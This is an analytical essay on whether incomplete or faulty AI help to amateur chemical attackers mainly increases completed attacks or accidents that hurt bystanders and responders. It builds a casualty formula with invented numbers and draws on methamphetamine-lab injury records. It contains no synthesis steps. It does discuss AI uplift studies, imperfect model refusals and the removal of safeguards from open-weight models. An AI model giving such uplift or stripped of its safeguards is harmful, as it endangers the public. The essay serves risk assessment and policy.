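# Partial AI help and amateur chemical attackers: who is more likely to be hurt

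## The question and what it turns on

A chemical attack is the deliberate use of a toxic chemical to hurt people. Armies have carried out the largest attacks, and an international treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, now bans chemical weapons. Small groups and individuals have also attempted attacks, mostly with far less training. Since the release of ChatGPT in 2022 gave the public access to capable AI models, governments and AI companies have asked whether such a model could let an untrained person do work that once required a chemist.

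Most of the discussion concerns help that works, but much of the help an amateur could get is incomplete or wrong in places, and nobody has established what effect that kind of help has. It might let more people get as far as an attack, leave more of them injured before they get there, or harm bystanders, such as a family upstairs who knew nothing about it. A government that expects mainly attacks will spend on detection, while one that expects mainly accidents needs fire crews and emergency doctors who know the hazards they may face. A company that tests only whether its model helps somebody finish a weapon learns nothing about the risk to bystanders.

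### Terms

AI companies and researchers use *uplift* to mean how much more a person can do with AI than with other available sources, such as a search engine or a library. If a chatbot repeats a textbook that the reader would have found anyway, there is no uplift, however alarming the answer looks. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study by Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, uses almost the same definition. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

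*Partial uplift* is help that gets a person further through a task without making them able to finish it reliably. For example, a man who would otherwise have called an electrician might ask a chatbot how to move a wall socket. If the advice is poor, he gets a shock, or the lights go out and he gives up. If the advice is mostly right, he finishes the job and plasters over the one remaining mistake, which shifts the risk from him to the other people who sleep in the house for years afterward.

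A *novice* is a person without training or laboratory experience in the relevant field, though researchers draw this line in different places. For the chemical part of their study, Gupta and colleagues required participants to have completed at least one college-level course in chemistry or a related subject, and to have no more than an unfinished degree or similar experience. Their "non-experts" therefore had more training than novices in the strict sense, and a result about them may not hold for people who know less.

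*Attacker injury* means unintended harm to the person making, moving or using the material. *Outsiders* are everyone else the attempt hurts: the intended victims, the *bystanders* (family, neighbours and passers-by who were never the target) and the *responders* (police, firefighters, medical staff and clean-up workers who come to the scene). An attempt becomes a *completed attack* when someone releases or uses the material against people, even if nobody is harmed. A garage accident is therefore not a completed attack, even if it kills three neighbours. The term *chemical attack* excludes explosives and biological toxins such as ricin, though evidence about them is sometimes the closest available.

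### Three positions

One view is that errors in AI help are a barrier to attacks. A novice who follows faulty instructions cannot tell which part is wrong, so the work stalls or causes an accident when only he is nearby. On this view, unreliable help wastes would-be attackers' time and injures some of them, but mostly leaves the public unharmed.

The case for the barrier itself comes largely from biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2026), in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, points out that AI-written laboratory instructions can contain critical errors that a non-expert cannot spot. She adds that even flawless instructions leave out *tacit knowledge*, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that writing conveys poorly. In her historical example, staff at a Soviet plant in Kazakhstan had extensive written protocols and samples for an anthrax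 weapon that colleagues in Russia had designed, but they still needed five years to produce it. If professionals with the full paperwork took that long, a beginner with a chatbot is unlikely to make much progress.

But she writes about weapons that never get made, not about people who hurt themselves trying to make them. That gap matters more in chemistry than in biology, because a failed bacterial culture often harms no one, while a toxic chemical can injure anyone in the room, whether or not the work is going well. The claim that errors mostly harm the attacker therefore assumes that he works alone and well away from other people. But an amateur has no laboratory, so he is likely to work at home, where others may live too.

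Specialists in chemical weapons have also expected fairly little from AI. *Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) draws on a year of surveys and interviews with experts, funded by the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and sums up the outlook for chemical weapons as "Incremental Gains, Not A Revolution". That conclusion is an informed judgement and predates the current models.

A rival position also starts from the fact that ignorance stops amateurs and sometimes injures them, but it draws the opposite conclusion. It holds that more accurate help removes the danger that used to stop people. That danger deters some people from starting, since trial and error can kill, as a former fighter of the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram remarked in the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026). It also injures some of those who do start. Without it,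 fewer attackers would be injured and more attacks would be completed, so a year with few accidents would not be reassuring.

Ryan Brobst, an analyst at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argues something close to this for conventional weapons. In *Overlooking the obvious* (Breaking Defense, 2026), he names technical incompetence and poor logistics as major causes of failed terrorist attacks and argues that greater access to information can overcome them. Part of his evidence is a comparison of the Boston Marathon bombing, which killed five people by his count, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He attributes most of the difference to knowledge, planning and logistics. Both attacks used explosives, so they are only an analogy for chemical attacks. The comparison also has a selection problem, because it includes only attacks that happened. It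 leaves out people who gave up or were injured at home by their own device, and the argument is correct only if the number of such people would change.

Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian take a position between these two in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism*, a brief for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS). They accept that AI makes inexperienced people more capable, but note that many attacks fail because of stress, inexperience or bad logistics, and say that AI cannot eliminate those constraints. They expect a modest rise in the competence of lower-level actors, which they think still matters where lone attackers are already a serious problem.

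The first two arguments concern what happens to a person who has decided to try, while the remaining one concerns how many people decide to. An AI that patiently answers every question might draw in people who would once have given up during their research. Attacks and accidents could then both increase, even if individual attempts became no more dangerous. If twice as many people start and each is a third less likely to get hurt, total injuries still rise by a third.

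The prediction combines a claim about attacks with a claim about accidents, and the two come from different bodies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by an international group of experts, makes the claim about attacks. It says AI systems can lower the expertise barriers around biological and chemical weapons, "allowing more actors to cause harm". *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) relays a similar warning, though only for biology, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of expert meetings. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, comes closer to the claim about accidents. The OPCW's expert group warned that misuse can come from insufficient expertise or over-reliance on automated outputs as well as from malice. Joining the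 two claims into one prediction is a short inference.

Pearl (2026), in *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons*, summarises Wall Street Journal reporting that hundreds of people around the world asked ChatGPT about these subjects in the summer of 2025. OpenAI told the newspaper that most of the questions concerned poisons, and experts who later reviewed the exchanges judged some of the answers "deadly accurate". This suggests some interest but is weak evidence about attempts, because questions are easy to ask and people ask about poison out of curiosity, out of fear, or because they are writing a detective novel. No one knows how many of these people would have typed the same question into a search engine ten years ago.

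Two objections apply especially to this position. Bajema and Zarka stress that greater capability does not by itself lead anyone to develop or use such weapons, because intent is still decisive. Byman and Subrahmanian, writing for CSIS, observe that terrorists tend to stick with what works, and that more than four in five attacks over the past ten years involved guns or one of a few kinds of bomb. If more people get help from AI, they might therefore just ask it about guns.

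The positions do make different predictions, which is what makes evidence useful here.

| What partial help mainly does | Completed attacks | Attacker injuries | Accidental injuries to bystanders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves novices with errors they cannot see | Little change | Rise | Little change, if the novice works alone |
| Removes errors that used to stop or injure people | Rise | Fall | Fall |
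| Draws more people into trying | Rise | Rise | Rise |

These possibilities could all be true. Errors might act as a barrier while models are often wrong, and the loss of danger might matter more once they are rarely wrong, with more people taking part at every stage. So it matters how good current models are.

### AI models in December 2026

The strongest models open to the public are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. They can work through long tasks on their own, and often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are some months behind. Much of the published evidence about AI help with dangerous science comes from older systems. One study cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, outperformed 94% of domain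 experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. That same year, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The uplift studies before then mostly found small effects or none, but the report notes that such studies "quickly become outdated". The same caution applies to a more recent laboratory trial in which novices had help from mid-2025 models. Newer models get more steps right and can work on a task for longer, so a person who would have got stuck halfway with a 2025 model might now get further.

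It is hard to say how much further that person would get. Public models refuse many dangerous requests, but the refusals are imperfect, and people can remove the safeguards from open-weight models entirely. Models make fewer errors than they used to, but according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, leading models still gave confident wrong answers at significant rates as of early 2026, and in one study models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. Confident wrong answers are the hardest kind for a novice to catch.

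### Why the evidence is indirect

No public study measures how partial AI help changes who gets hurt. The obvious design would be an *uplift trial*, an experiment that compares people who have AI help with people who have only other sources. But it would be unethical to have participants make poison, and a researcher who came close to doing so might break national security law or the Chemical Weapons Convention. Researchers therefore often use a *proxy task*, a harmless task that needs skills like those of a dangerous one. Such a task will hardly ever injure anyone, so researchers can use it to learn whether AI helps people finish, but they can learn almost nothing about injuries along the way.

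The other common method is to grade plans on paper. Gupta and colleagues had participants write attack plans with and without a model, and specialists scored the plans for accuracy, completeness, and the chances of completing each stage, of escaping the authorities, and of delivering the weapon and causing mass casualties. Plans had to address the planner's own protection, but the rubric did not score the chance that the planner or a neighbour would get hurt. The study confirmed a material uplift only for radiological weapons. All its scenarios aimed for at least 100 casualties, more than a plot against a single household would cause.

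The *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges that chemistry has had less attention than biology. Bajema and Zarka found much of the literature on AI and weapons of mass destruction speculative, with few historical cases or solid datasets behind it, so they consulted experts.

Any answer must draw on evidence collected for other purposes. Records from illegal drug laboratories offer evidence about who gets hurt when amateurs handle toxic chemicals at home, but those amateurs want a product to sell and don't intend to release it on anyone. Failed chemical plots involve the right motive, but there are few of them, and if the police stopped a plot early, we can't know how it would have ended. Older kinds of partial help, such as printed manuals and internet forums, are a precedent, though a manual cannot answer a follow-up question. Trials with novices isolate the effect of AI but don't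 reproduce the danger of a real attempt. In recorded cases where people consulted a chatbot before an attack, the danger was real, but we don't know what they would have done without the chatbot. Terrorism databases contain only incidents that somebody noticed and recorded, so they would miss an amateur who hurt himself, blamed cleaning products at the hospital and never tried again.

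## A simple model of who gets hurt

How many people get hurt depends on a few quantities, and writing them as a formula shows which ones the three positions disagree about. Researchers have built such formulas for other AI risks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) estimates the damage from cyberattacks by multiplying four factors: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries, how likely an attempt is to succeed and how much damage a success does. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar formula for cyber and biological misuse, and splits the chance of success into stages that must all go right.

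An amateur's chance of success depends heavily on the number of stages. Someone with a 50% chance at each of ten stages finishes about once in 1,000 tries, while a professional with a 90% chance at each finishes about once in three. If AI took over five of the stages, the amateur would finish once in 32 tries, while the professional's chances would less than double. *Who Should We Fear More*, a mathematical model of biological risk, makes the general point that powerful actors are the most likely source of an attack that takes many steps, even though weak actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weak actors can quickly become the more likely source.

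In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) applied this kind of chain to lone attackers who try to start an epidemic. Righetti estimates that AI able to coach novices through both the laboratory work and the planning would raise the yearly chance of such an epidemic from 0.15% to about 1%. The 90% range for the second figure is 0.15% to 13%, which reflects how much guesswork goes into the factors.

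These formulas include only the harm from successful attacks. That makes sense for hacking, because a failed break-in to a computer network rarely injures anyone, but a formula for chemical attacks also needs a term for accidents.

### The formula

Suppose *N* people start looking into a chemical attack. A share *h* of them get as far as hazardous work, meaning that they handle material that could injure someone. Each person who gets that far has a chance *a* of an accident that ends the attempt. Those who avoid an accident each have a chance *c* of completing an attack. The others get stuck, lose interest or end up under arrest, and in the simple version of the model they hurt nobody. An accident hurts *b* outsiders on average, and a completed attack hurts *v*. Then:

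Outsiders hurt = *N h* [*a b* + (1 − *a*) *c v*]

Attackers hurt = *N h a*

*N h* is the number of people who reach hazardous work. Inside the brackets, *a b* is the average number of outsiders that each of them hurts by accident, and (1 − *a*) *c v* is the average number that each hurts by attacking. The average *b* can be well below one because it includes accidents that happened when nobody else was home. It also counts injured responders, such as firefighters who breathe in something harmful. The formula for attackers assumes that each accident injures one of them and that a completed attack injures none, so it undercounts injuries among people who release poison by hand.

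The three positions concern different variables. If errors are a barrier, poor help raises *a* and keeps *c* low. If danger used to stop people, good help lowers *a* and raises *c*. If AI draws people in, it raises *N* or *h*.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Real values would be hard to find. Anterola and colleagues found the public evidence on biological misuse too thin to support even a minimum figure. Nine cybersecurity experts who estimated AI's effect for Murray and colleagues disagreed far more about quantities like *N* and *v*, such as the number of attackers and the damage done, than about probabilities.

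Let 1,000 people start, let an accident hurt half an outsider on average, and let a completed attack hurt ten.

| | No AI help | Error-prone help | Accurate help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who reach hazardous work (*h*) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Chance of an accident (*a*) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Chance of completing an attack otherwise (*c*) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Completed attacks | 0.4 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
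| Attackers hurt | 10 | 30 | 10 |
| Outsiders hurt by accidents | 5 | 15 | 5 |
| Outsiders hurt by attacks | 4 | 7 | 18 |
| All outsiders hurt | 9 | 22 | 23 |

Without AI, 50 of the 1,000 people reach hazardous work. Ten have accidents, which hurt five outsiders. The other 40 each have a 1% chance of completing an attack, which makes 0.4 attacks and four more outsiders hurt. (A fraction of an attack is an average. If the same 1,000 people started over and over again, there would be two attacks in every five rounds.)

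Error-prone help makes each hazardous attempt slightly less likely to end in an attack, because more of them end in accidents. Completed attacks still rise from 0.4 to 0.7, since twice as many people get far enough to try. Faulty instructions can therefore make any given attempt more likely to fail and still leave the public worse off. To keep harm to outsiders at nine, error-prone help would have to reduce the number of people doing hazardous work from 50 to about 41. This is possible if the errors come early and people give up before they handle anything dangerous. It's much less plausible if the AI is good at the reading and planning but bad at the practical work.

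Almost as many outsiders are hurt with error-prone help as with accurate help, but they are mostly different people. With error-prone help, 15 of the 22 outsiders hurt are injured in accidents, so they are mainly the attacker's family, neighbours and emergency crews. With accurate help, 18 of the 23 are hurt in attacks. If a company's test counted only completed attacks, accurate help would look more than twice as dangerous as error-prone help. If it counted only injured attackers, accurate help would appear to make no difference.

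The near tie between 22 and 23 depends on the assumption that a completed attack hurts ten people. If it hurt only five, error-prone help would be worse for outsiders, at 18.5 against 14 for accurate help. If it hurt 100, accurate help would be far worse, at 185 against 85 for error-prone help. The two kinds of help are equally bad for outsiders when the average attack hurts about nine people.

### When accidents protect outsiders

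An accident that stops a would-be poisoner can still leave other people worse off, because it may hurt them and most amateurs would never have completed an attack anyway.

Take one person who is already doing hazardous work. If he has an accident, *b* outsiders get hurt on average. If he doesn't, he has a chance *c* of completing an attack that hurts *v*, so the expected number is *c v*. More accidents therefore lower harm to outsiders only if *c v* is greater than *b*. (In calculus terms, the derivative of outsiders hurt with respect to *a* is *N h* (*b* − *c v*), which is negative only when *c v* > *b*.)

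In the example without AI, *c v* is 0.1 and *b* is 0.5, so each extra accident prevents a tenth of an injury to outsiders and causes half of one, on average. If the chance of an accident rises from 0.2 to 0.3 and nothing else changes, the number of outsiders hurt rises from 9 to 11. If a completed attack instead hurts 100 people, *c v* is 1, and the same rise in accidents lowers the number of outsiders hurt from 45 to 42.5. More accidents reduce the number of outsiders hurt only when a completed attack hurts more than 50 people on average. In both versions, the number of injured attackers rises from 10 to 15.

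Under this condition, the less likely amateurs are to complete an attack, the weaker the case that their accidents protect anyone. If only one in 1,000 of those who avoided an accident went on to complete an attack, the average attack would have to hurt more than 500 people before an extra accident benefited outsiders. Better help raises *c*, which makes the condition easier to meet, but it also makes accidents rarer, so accidents might have nearly stopped by the time they start to protect the public.

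Accident records, such as those from illegal drug laboratories, can be used to estimate *b*, and trials with novices give some idea of *c*. Neither source is much help in estimating *v*.

### What the model leaves out

The formula treats each person as a set of fixed chances. Brown and Cox (2011) object to this whole approach in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*. Unlike an earthquake, an attacker can do research, compare plans and wait. Someone who acts only when the odds look good will succeed more often than an impatient person with the same skills, so *c* depends partly on temperament. The formula also omits four things that could change the answer.

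#### Accidents that expose a plot

In the model, an accident stops only the person who has it. In reality it may also lead police to his accomplices, or to material that someone else was going to use, and so protect outsiders more than it does in the model. If exposure prevents *d* further injuries per accident, the condition becomes *c v* + *d* > *b*. In the example without AI, if one accident in ten exposed accomplices who would otherwise have hurt five people, *d* would be 0.5, which is enough for more accidents to reduce harm to outsiders. A man working alone has no accomplices to expose, so for him *d* is probably close to zero.

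Exposure also depends on somebody understanding what the accident means. In August 2017, for example, a blast destroyed a house in Alcanar, south of Barcelona, where police believed a terrorist cell had been preparing bombs. According to CNN (2017), the explosion killed one person in the house, seriously injured another and hurt six more people, but the authorities did not immediately understand its significance. The next day an attacker drove a van into crowds in Barcelona, and hours later other members of the cell attacked people in the town of Cambrils. The two attacks killed at least 14 people. The Catalan police chief called the Barcelona attack more rudimentary than the original plan, so the accident may well have saved lives by destroying the explosives, but it did not lead police to the rest of the cell in time.

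#### Survivors who try again

The model also assumes that an accident ends the attempt for good. If some survivors try again, accidents protect outsiders less. Suppose a share *s* of the people who have accidents start again with the same odds as before. The condition then becomes (1 − *s*) *c v* > *b*. In the version where an attack hurts 100 people, a retry rate of one half is enough to cancel the whole benefit, so 50 outsiders get hurt whether the chance of an accident is 0.2 or 0.3. If the survivors have learned something, *c* is higher the second time and the extra accidents do net harm. A chatbot that helped a survivor work out what had gone wrong could raise both *s* and *c*.

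How many injured attackers would try again is mostly a guess. Righetti estimated something similar for biological attackers, assuming that of those who put in a month of effort, about a third would keep going for three months and 8% for a year. The estimate drew on past terrorist plots and a survey of forecasters, with studies of diets, New Year's resolutions and gym memberships as a rough check. People who give up a diet have not usually been injured by it, so these figures may overstate how many would persist after an injury. But in the forecasts Righetti collected, the minority willing to spend at least six months accounted for about 85% of the expected laboratory successes among science graduates.

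#### Rare, very large attacks

A few very large attacks can account for most of the average *v*. Suppose that 99 completed attacks in 100 hurt ten people each and the remaining one hurts 10,000. The average is then about 110, which is high enough for accidents to protect outsiders in the example. A record of 50 such attacks would more likely than not contain none of the large ones, and in that case anyone who relied on it would estimate *v* at ten and get the sign wrong.

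Terrorist attacks seem to follow this kind of pattern. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* found that their severity is scale-invariant, largely regardless of the weapon, and chemical or biological weapons were one of the categories it examined. This means attacks have no typical size. Each tenfold increase in casualties makes an attack rarer by about the same factor, whatever the starting number. A few attacks can therefore dominate the average number of casualties.

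This favors the view that accidents protect outsiders and that accurate help is the greater danger. It does so less strongly if very large attacks need skills that amateurs lack even with help, because *v* should then be the average for amateurs rather than for everyone. Some evidence suggests that limited education doesn't rule out multiple deaths. *Foundational Datasets* (Binder, 2025), a summary of databases at the University of Maryland, counts 12 individuals whose plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials each killed at least five people, for a total of 203 deaths. Only one of the 12 had a known advanced education. But all of them had criminal rather than ideological motives, and 203 deaths across all their plots is far short of 10,000 injuries in one attack. Accidents can also be unusually large, for instance in a block of flats, which would raise *b*.

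#### People who would have used another weapon

The model counts a person who gives up on chemicals as harmless, but he may switch to a conventional weapon, such as a knife. Binder found 32 plots with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that the plotters were known to have abandoned, and 12 of them led to a later conventional plot. In 2017, a cell in Sydney dropped a chemical plan and tried to bomb an aircraft instead, then returned to chemicals when that failed. These counts of plots don't measure how many people the later conventional plots hurt.

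Even a little switching matters in the example. Error-prone help brings 50 more people to hazardous work and hurts 13 more outsiders. If the chemical project kept two of those 50 from shootings or stabbings that would each have hurt seven people, the help would have slightly reduced the harm to outsiders. The model therefore overstates the damage AI does by drawing people toward chemicals. It also understates what an accident prevents, because a badly hurt person may never carry out a shooting or stabbing either.

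Terrorists have switched methods before, and the switch changed the number of casualties. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that after airports installed metal detectors in January 1973, hijackings fell sharply but other hostage-taking rose over the next three years. The kidnappings that terrorists mainly turned to caused more casualties than hijackings had. *Choose Your Weapon* (Koehler-Derrick and Milton, 2017), which uses data on more than 350 terrorist organisations, found that a group's goals and size both affect its choice between guns and bombs. This suggests that groups respond to what is practical for them, but it is less clear that a lone amateur fixated on poison would.

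Binder raises the possibility in a footnote that governments might sometimes do better not to push plotters from unconventional weapons to conventional ones, if the conventional plot is more likely to go unnoticed and succeed. AI companies face a similar problem when they decide which requests a model should refuse. Brobst's article in Breaking Defense urges them to treat conventional threats as similarly important and to weigh how likely a threat is as well as how large.

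Accurate information can also deter attackers. In an example from Brown and Cox, an attacker has two plans, one with a 60% chance of success and the other with 30%, and can try only one. Without research, he tries the better plan. If research could tell him whether each plan would work, there is a 28% chance he would learn that neither would, and so not attack. Brown and Cox treat this as the case with the lowest risk. But on their own numbers, the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%, because he no longer wastes his one try on a plan that would fail.

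## Accident records from illegal drug laboratories

The largest public record of untrained people doing hazardous chemistry at home comes from illegal drug production. Most of it concerns small American laboratories that made methamphetamine, a stimulant. GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, notes that people with little knowledge of chemistry can make the drug. The records provide evidence about two quantities in the model, the chance of an accident (*a*) and the number of outsiders an accident hurts (*b*), but much more about *b*.

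### What counts as an incident

The Agency for Toxic Substances and Disease Registry, a federal health agency, ran two surveillance systems for chemical releases, one from 1991 to 2009 and its successor from 2010 to 2014. Health departments in the participating states gathered reports from police, fire departments, environmental agencies, hospitals, poison centres and the news media.

An incident meant an uncontrolled or illegal release of a hazardous substance or, in the first system, the threat of one. *Public Health Consequences Among First Responders to Emergency Events* (Cooper, Souther and colleagues, 2000) explains that the existence of a laboratory alone did not count. A man who made the drug in his kitchen for a year without a leak would not appear in the data, even if the police arrested him. Reporting was also voluntary, and the police sometimes had reason to withhold a report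 because it could endanger an investigation.

The second system was narrower. Melnikova, Wu and colleagues (2020) report in *National Toxic Substances Incidents Program* that it no longer counted threatened releases, and that it counted incidents in homes only if they led to a public health action such as an evacuation. They warn that the two systems' figures are not comparable. The second system recorded 248 people injured by methamphetamine chemicals in nine states. It closed in 2014 when its funding ended, eight years before the release of ChatGPT, so its records cannot be used to check whether AI has changed how often Americans hurt themselves with home chemistry.

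### Who gets hurt

Melnikova, Orr and colleagues, in *Injuries from Methamphetamine-Related Chemical Incidents*, analysed 1,325 incidents from 2001 to 2012 in Louisiana, New York, Oregon, Utah and Wisconsin. Only 87 of the incidents (7%) caused injuries, to 162 people in total. The injured included 42 law enforcement officers, seven firefighters, one other responder and 14 employees of places such as motels and treatment centres. Another 97 were members of the "general public", and one person's category is unknown. The two adults who died were a law enforcement officer and a person found in a laboratory who may have been making the drug.

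The "general public" category is hard to interpret because it includes the producers as well as their families and neighbours. At least 26 of the 97 people in it were children. Together with the responders and employees, they bring the number of injured people who were not adult producers to at least 90, or 56% of the total. Nobody can now tell how many of the remaining 71 were producers. If all of them were, the share of non-producers stays at 56%, but if half were other members of the household, it rises to more than three-quarters.

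Nineteen of the injured children went to hospital. (The study says that 19 children were also admitted, but this must be a mistake, because its figures for each period allow at most 18.)

Earlier studies covered more states and found more injured responders. Cooper, Souther and colleagues counted 112 incidents from 1996 to 1999 that injured 155 people, 79 of them police, firefighters, ambulance crews or hospital staff. In *Acute Public Health Consequences of Methamphetamine Laboratories*, Cooper, Rice and colleagues (2005) counted 1,791 incidents in 16 states between January 2000 and June 2004 that injured 947 people, nine of them fatally. Police officers made up 56% of the injured. Some of these incidents also appear in the five-state study, so the two studies are not independent.

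An accident in April 1996 injured one producer and eight outsiders. Two people were making the drug in an apartment when an explosion burned one of them. Nobody told the hospital what had caused the burns, and three employees at the hospital became nauseous and vomited while treating the patient. Fumes from the fire irritated the eyes and lungs of three ambulance workers and two police officers.

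The studies don't include a count of injured neighbours. In the 16 states, the authorities evacuated at least 2,732 people, typically about five at a time but once as many as 300. Recent European cases suggest a similar mixture of disruption and harm, though these laboratories may have been larger and more professional. When a suspected drug laboratory burned in Kortrijk, Belgium, in October 2026, residents of 12 nearby homes had to leave and two firefighters suffered minor injuries (The Brussels Times, *Drug lab found in warehouse fire in Kortrijk*, 2026). An explosion in Rotterdam in January 2024 killed three people, one of them a 22-year-old who was working in the laboratory, and damaged neighbouring flats (Darroch, *Prosecutors demand jail for blast that killed three in drugs lab*, 2026).

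US police must report how many children each laboratory affected, so children are easier to count. GAO gives a total of more than 21,000 from 2002 to 2011, but this includes children who only lived at a site or had visited it. Some of the harm did not involve a fire or explosion. In 2009, a 20-month-old boy in Kentucky died after drinking a corrosive liquid that adults making the drug had left in the trailer where he lived. Missouri took 653 children into state custody between 2006 and 2011 after finding that they had been exposed to a laboratory.

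#### Producers have fewer injuries, but worse ones

Outsiders' share of the injured would look smaller if the count allowed for severity. In the 16-state study, the most common injuries were irritated airways and headaches, and burns made up only 8%. In the five-state study, 42 of the 44 people with burns were members of the general public, the category that includes producers, and none were police officers or firefighters.

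*Health Effects from Reported Exposure to Methamphetamine Labs*, by Thrasher, Von Derau and Burgess, offers the clearest comparison because it separates producers from everyone else. It covers calls to Washington State's poison centre from 1999 to 2004 about 198 people exposed to known or suspected laboratories. Hospitals admitted nine of the 21 producers (43%), compared with 3% of police officers, 3% of other adults, and either 4% or 8% of children, for whom the paper gives inconsistent figures. All the skin burns were among producers.

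The true gap is probably smaller. A producer with a cough has good reason to keep quiet about it, so the producers in these records are likely to be the badly hurt ones. A worried neighbour with a headache may call the poison centre even if the laboratory didn't cause it. But serious burns are harder to hide than a headache, and bringing 43% down to 3% would take about 280 hidden mild cases, because the nine admitted producers would have to be nine out of 300 rather than nine out of 21.

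#### What this implies for *b*

The five-state study gives a rough range for *b*. Dividing the 90 known outsiders by all 1,325 incidents gives 0.07 per incident, and dividing them by the 87 incidents with injuries gives about one. The worked example's invented value of 0.5 lies within this range. Neither calculation matches the model exactly. The first includes minor leaks and releases during thefts of ingredients, which would not have ended an attempt. The second leaves out accidents that ended an attempt without hurting anyone.

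Both also include officers who were hurt when no accident had happened. In March 1999, for instance, three police officers suffered irritated airways while raiding a home laboratory. The poison-centre records suggest that this was common. Of the 31 officers in those records, 19 had been at a laboratory that was set up but not running, and only one at a laboratory that was running.

The model assumes that someone who is arrested hurts nobody, but these cases contradict that. If each arrest injures a few officers on average, anything that draws more people into hazardous work adds to the harm, even if the help they get is accurate and they never have an accident.

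### What happened when production got easier

American laboratory records also provide a partial test of what happens when a hazardous task becomes easier for amateurs. From 2004, states and then the federal government restricted sales of a key ingredient. GAO reports that police recorded over 24,000 laboratory incidents nationwide in 2004, about 7,000 in 2007 and more than 15,000 in 2010. These figures count seizures of laboratories, dump sites, chemicals and glassware, not accidents. Officials attributed the rise after 2007 mainly to a simpler way of making small amounts and to buyers who got around the sales limits.

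This fits the view that easier work draws more people into trying, but does not prove it. Two causes acted at the same time, and the evidence for their importance is officials' judgement. Smaller laboratories also mean that more of them are needed to make the same amount of drug. The counts also depended on who paid for the clean-up. When federal money ran out for much of 2011, local governments left at least a third of the laboratories they knew about unseized, according to an Associated Press report that Melnikova, Orr and colleagues cite.

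The five-state study divides its injuries into the same three phases. The number of incidents it covers rose until 2004, fell until 2007 and then rose again.

| | 2001–2004 | 2005–2007 | 2008–2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of incidents with injuries | 4.8% | 5.0% | 10.1% |
| People hurt | 57 | 44 | 61 |
| Responders | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Employees | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Children | 15 | 8 | 3 |
| Others in the general public, including producers | 13 | 17 | 41 |
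| Known outsiders as a share of people hurt | 77% | 61% | 31% |
| People with burns | 14 | 3 | 27 |
| Share of injured people who went to hospital | 75% | 86% | 90% |

The share of incidents with injuries doubled in the last period, even though the work had become easier. The share of injured people whom hospitals admitted also rose, from 19% in the first period to 34% in the last. Melnikova, Orr and colleagues link the increase in burns to new and hazardous production methods. This suggests that a method can be simpler to use but no less dangerous. AI help could have the same effect if it made the work easier to follow without making it safer.

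But part of the doubling may come from the change of surveillance system in 2010. The new system left out minor incidents in homes, so the remaining ones would have looked more harmful on average even if nothing else had changed. This could also explain part of the rise in hospital care.

Evidence from a burn centre, which the change of system did not affect, supports part of the trend. *Resurgence of methamphetamine related burns and injuries* reports a recent increase in burns and compares 18 newer patients, most of whom had used the simpler method, with 29 earlier ones. The newer patients needed more operations and stayed longer in hospital, but the area burned and overall injury severity did not increase significantly. This suggests that burns became more common rather than much worse. With only 47 patients, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

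Claims about burns from this period need some care. The Associated Press (2012) surveyed hospitals in the states with the most methamphetamine activity and found that up to a third of patients in some burn units had been hurt while making the drug. One burn centre director in the same story, as carried by the Lincoln Daily News (2012), said that 25 to 35% of patients had tested positive for methamphetamine. That would include people who took the drug and were then burned in an ordinary kitchen fire. GAO cites an estimate with the same range, but describes it as the share of burn patients hurt by laboratories.

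The most surprising change is that known outsiders fell from 77% of the injured to 31%, while the group that includes producers grew from 13 people to 41. Smaller laboratories may have endangered fewer people besides the producer, and the study suggests that police training may also have helped. The way the new system treats home incidents could also have changed the mix of injured people in the records. Whatever the cause, *b* varies, so a single measurement of it can't be applied to every kind of home chemistry.

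### The missing denominator

None of these records shows how likely an attempt is to end in an accident, because nobody counts the attempts that go smoothly. The share of incidents that caused injuries was 53% in the 1996–1999 study, 31% in the 16-state study, and 5% for 2001 to 2004 in the five-state study. The last two studies used data from the same surveillance system and overlapping years, and all five states were among the 16. The large gap between them probably has more to do with what each state recorded than with the chemistry. Melnikova, Orr and colleagues themselves say that data quality varied with each state's relationship with the police.

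Two other estimates leave wide uncertainty about how many laboratories burn or explode. Cooper, Rice and colleagues repeat an estimate from 1992 that 20 to 30% of known laboratories were discovered because of a fire or explosion. *An Investigation into the Prevalence of Methamphetamine Related Enquiries* cites an estimate that police discover only one illegal drug laboratory in ten. If both are right, then out of 1,000 laboratories the police know of 100, about 25 of them because of a fire or explosion. The share of all laboratories that had a fire or explosion would be 2.5% if none of the other 900 did, and 25% if those 900 had them as often as the known ones. The true figure is probably nearer the lower end, since a fire is one of the things that reveals a hidden laboratory.

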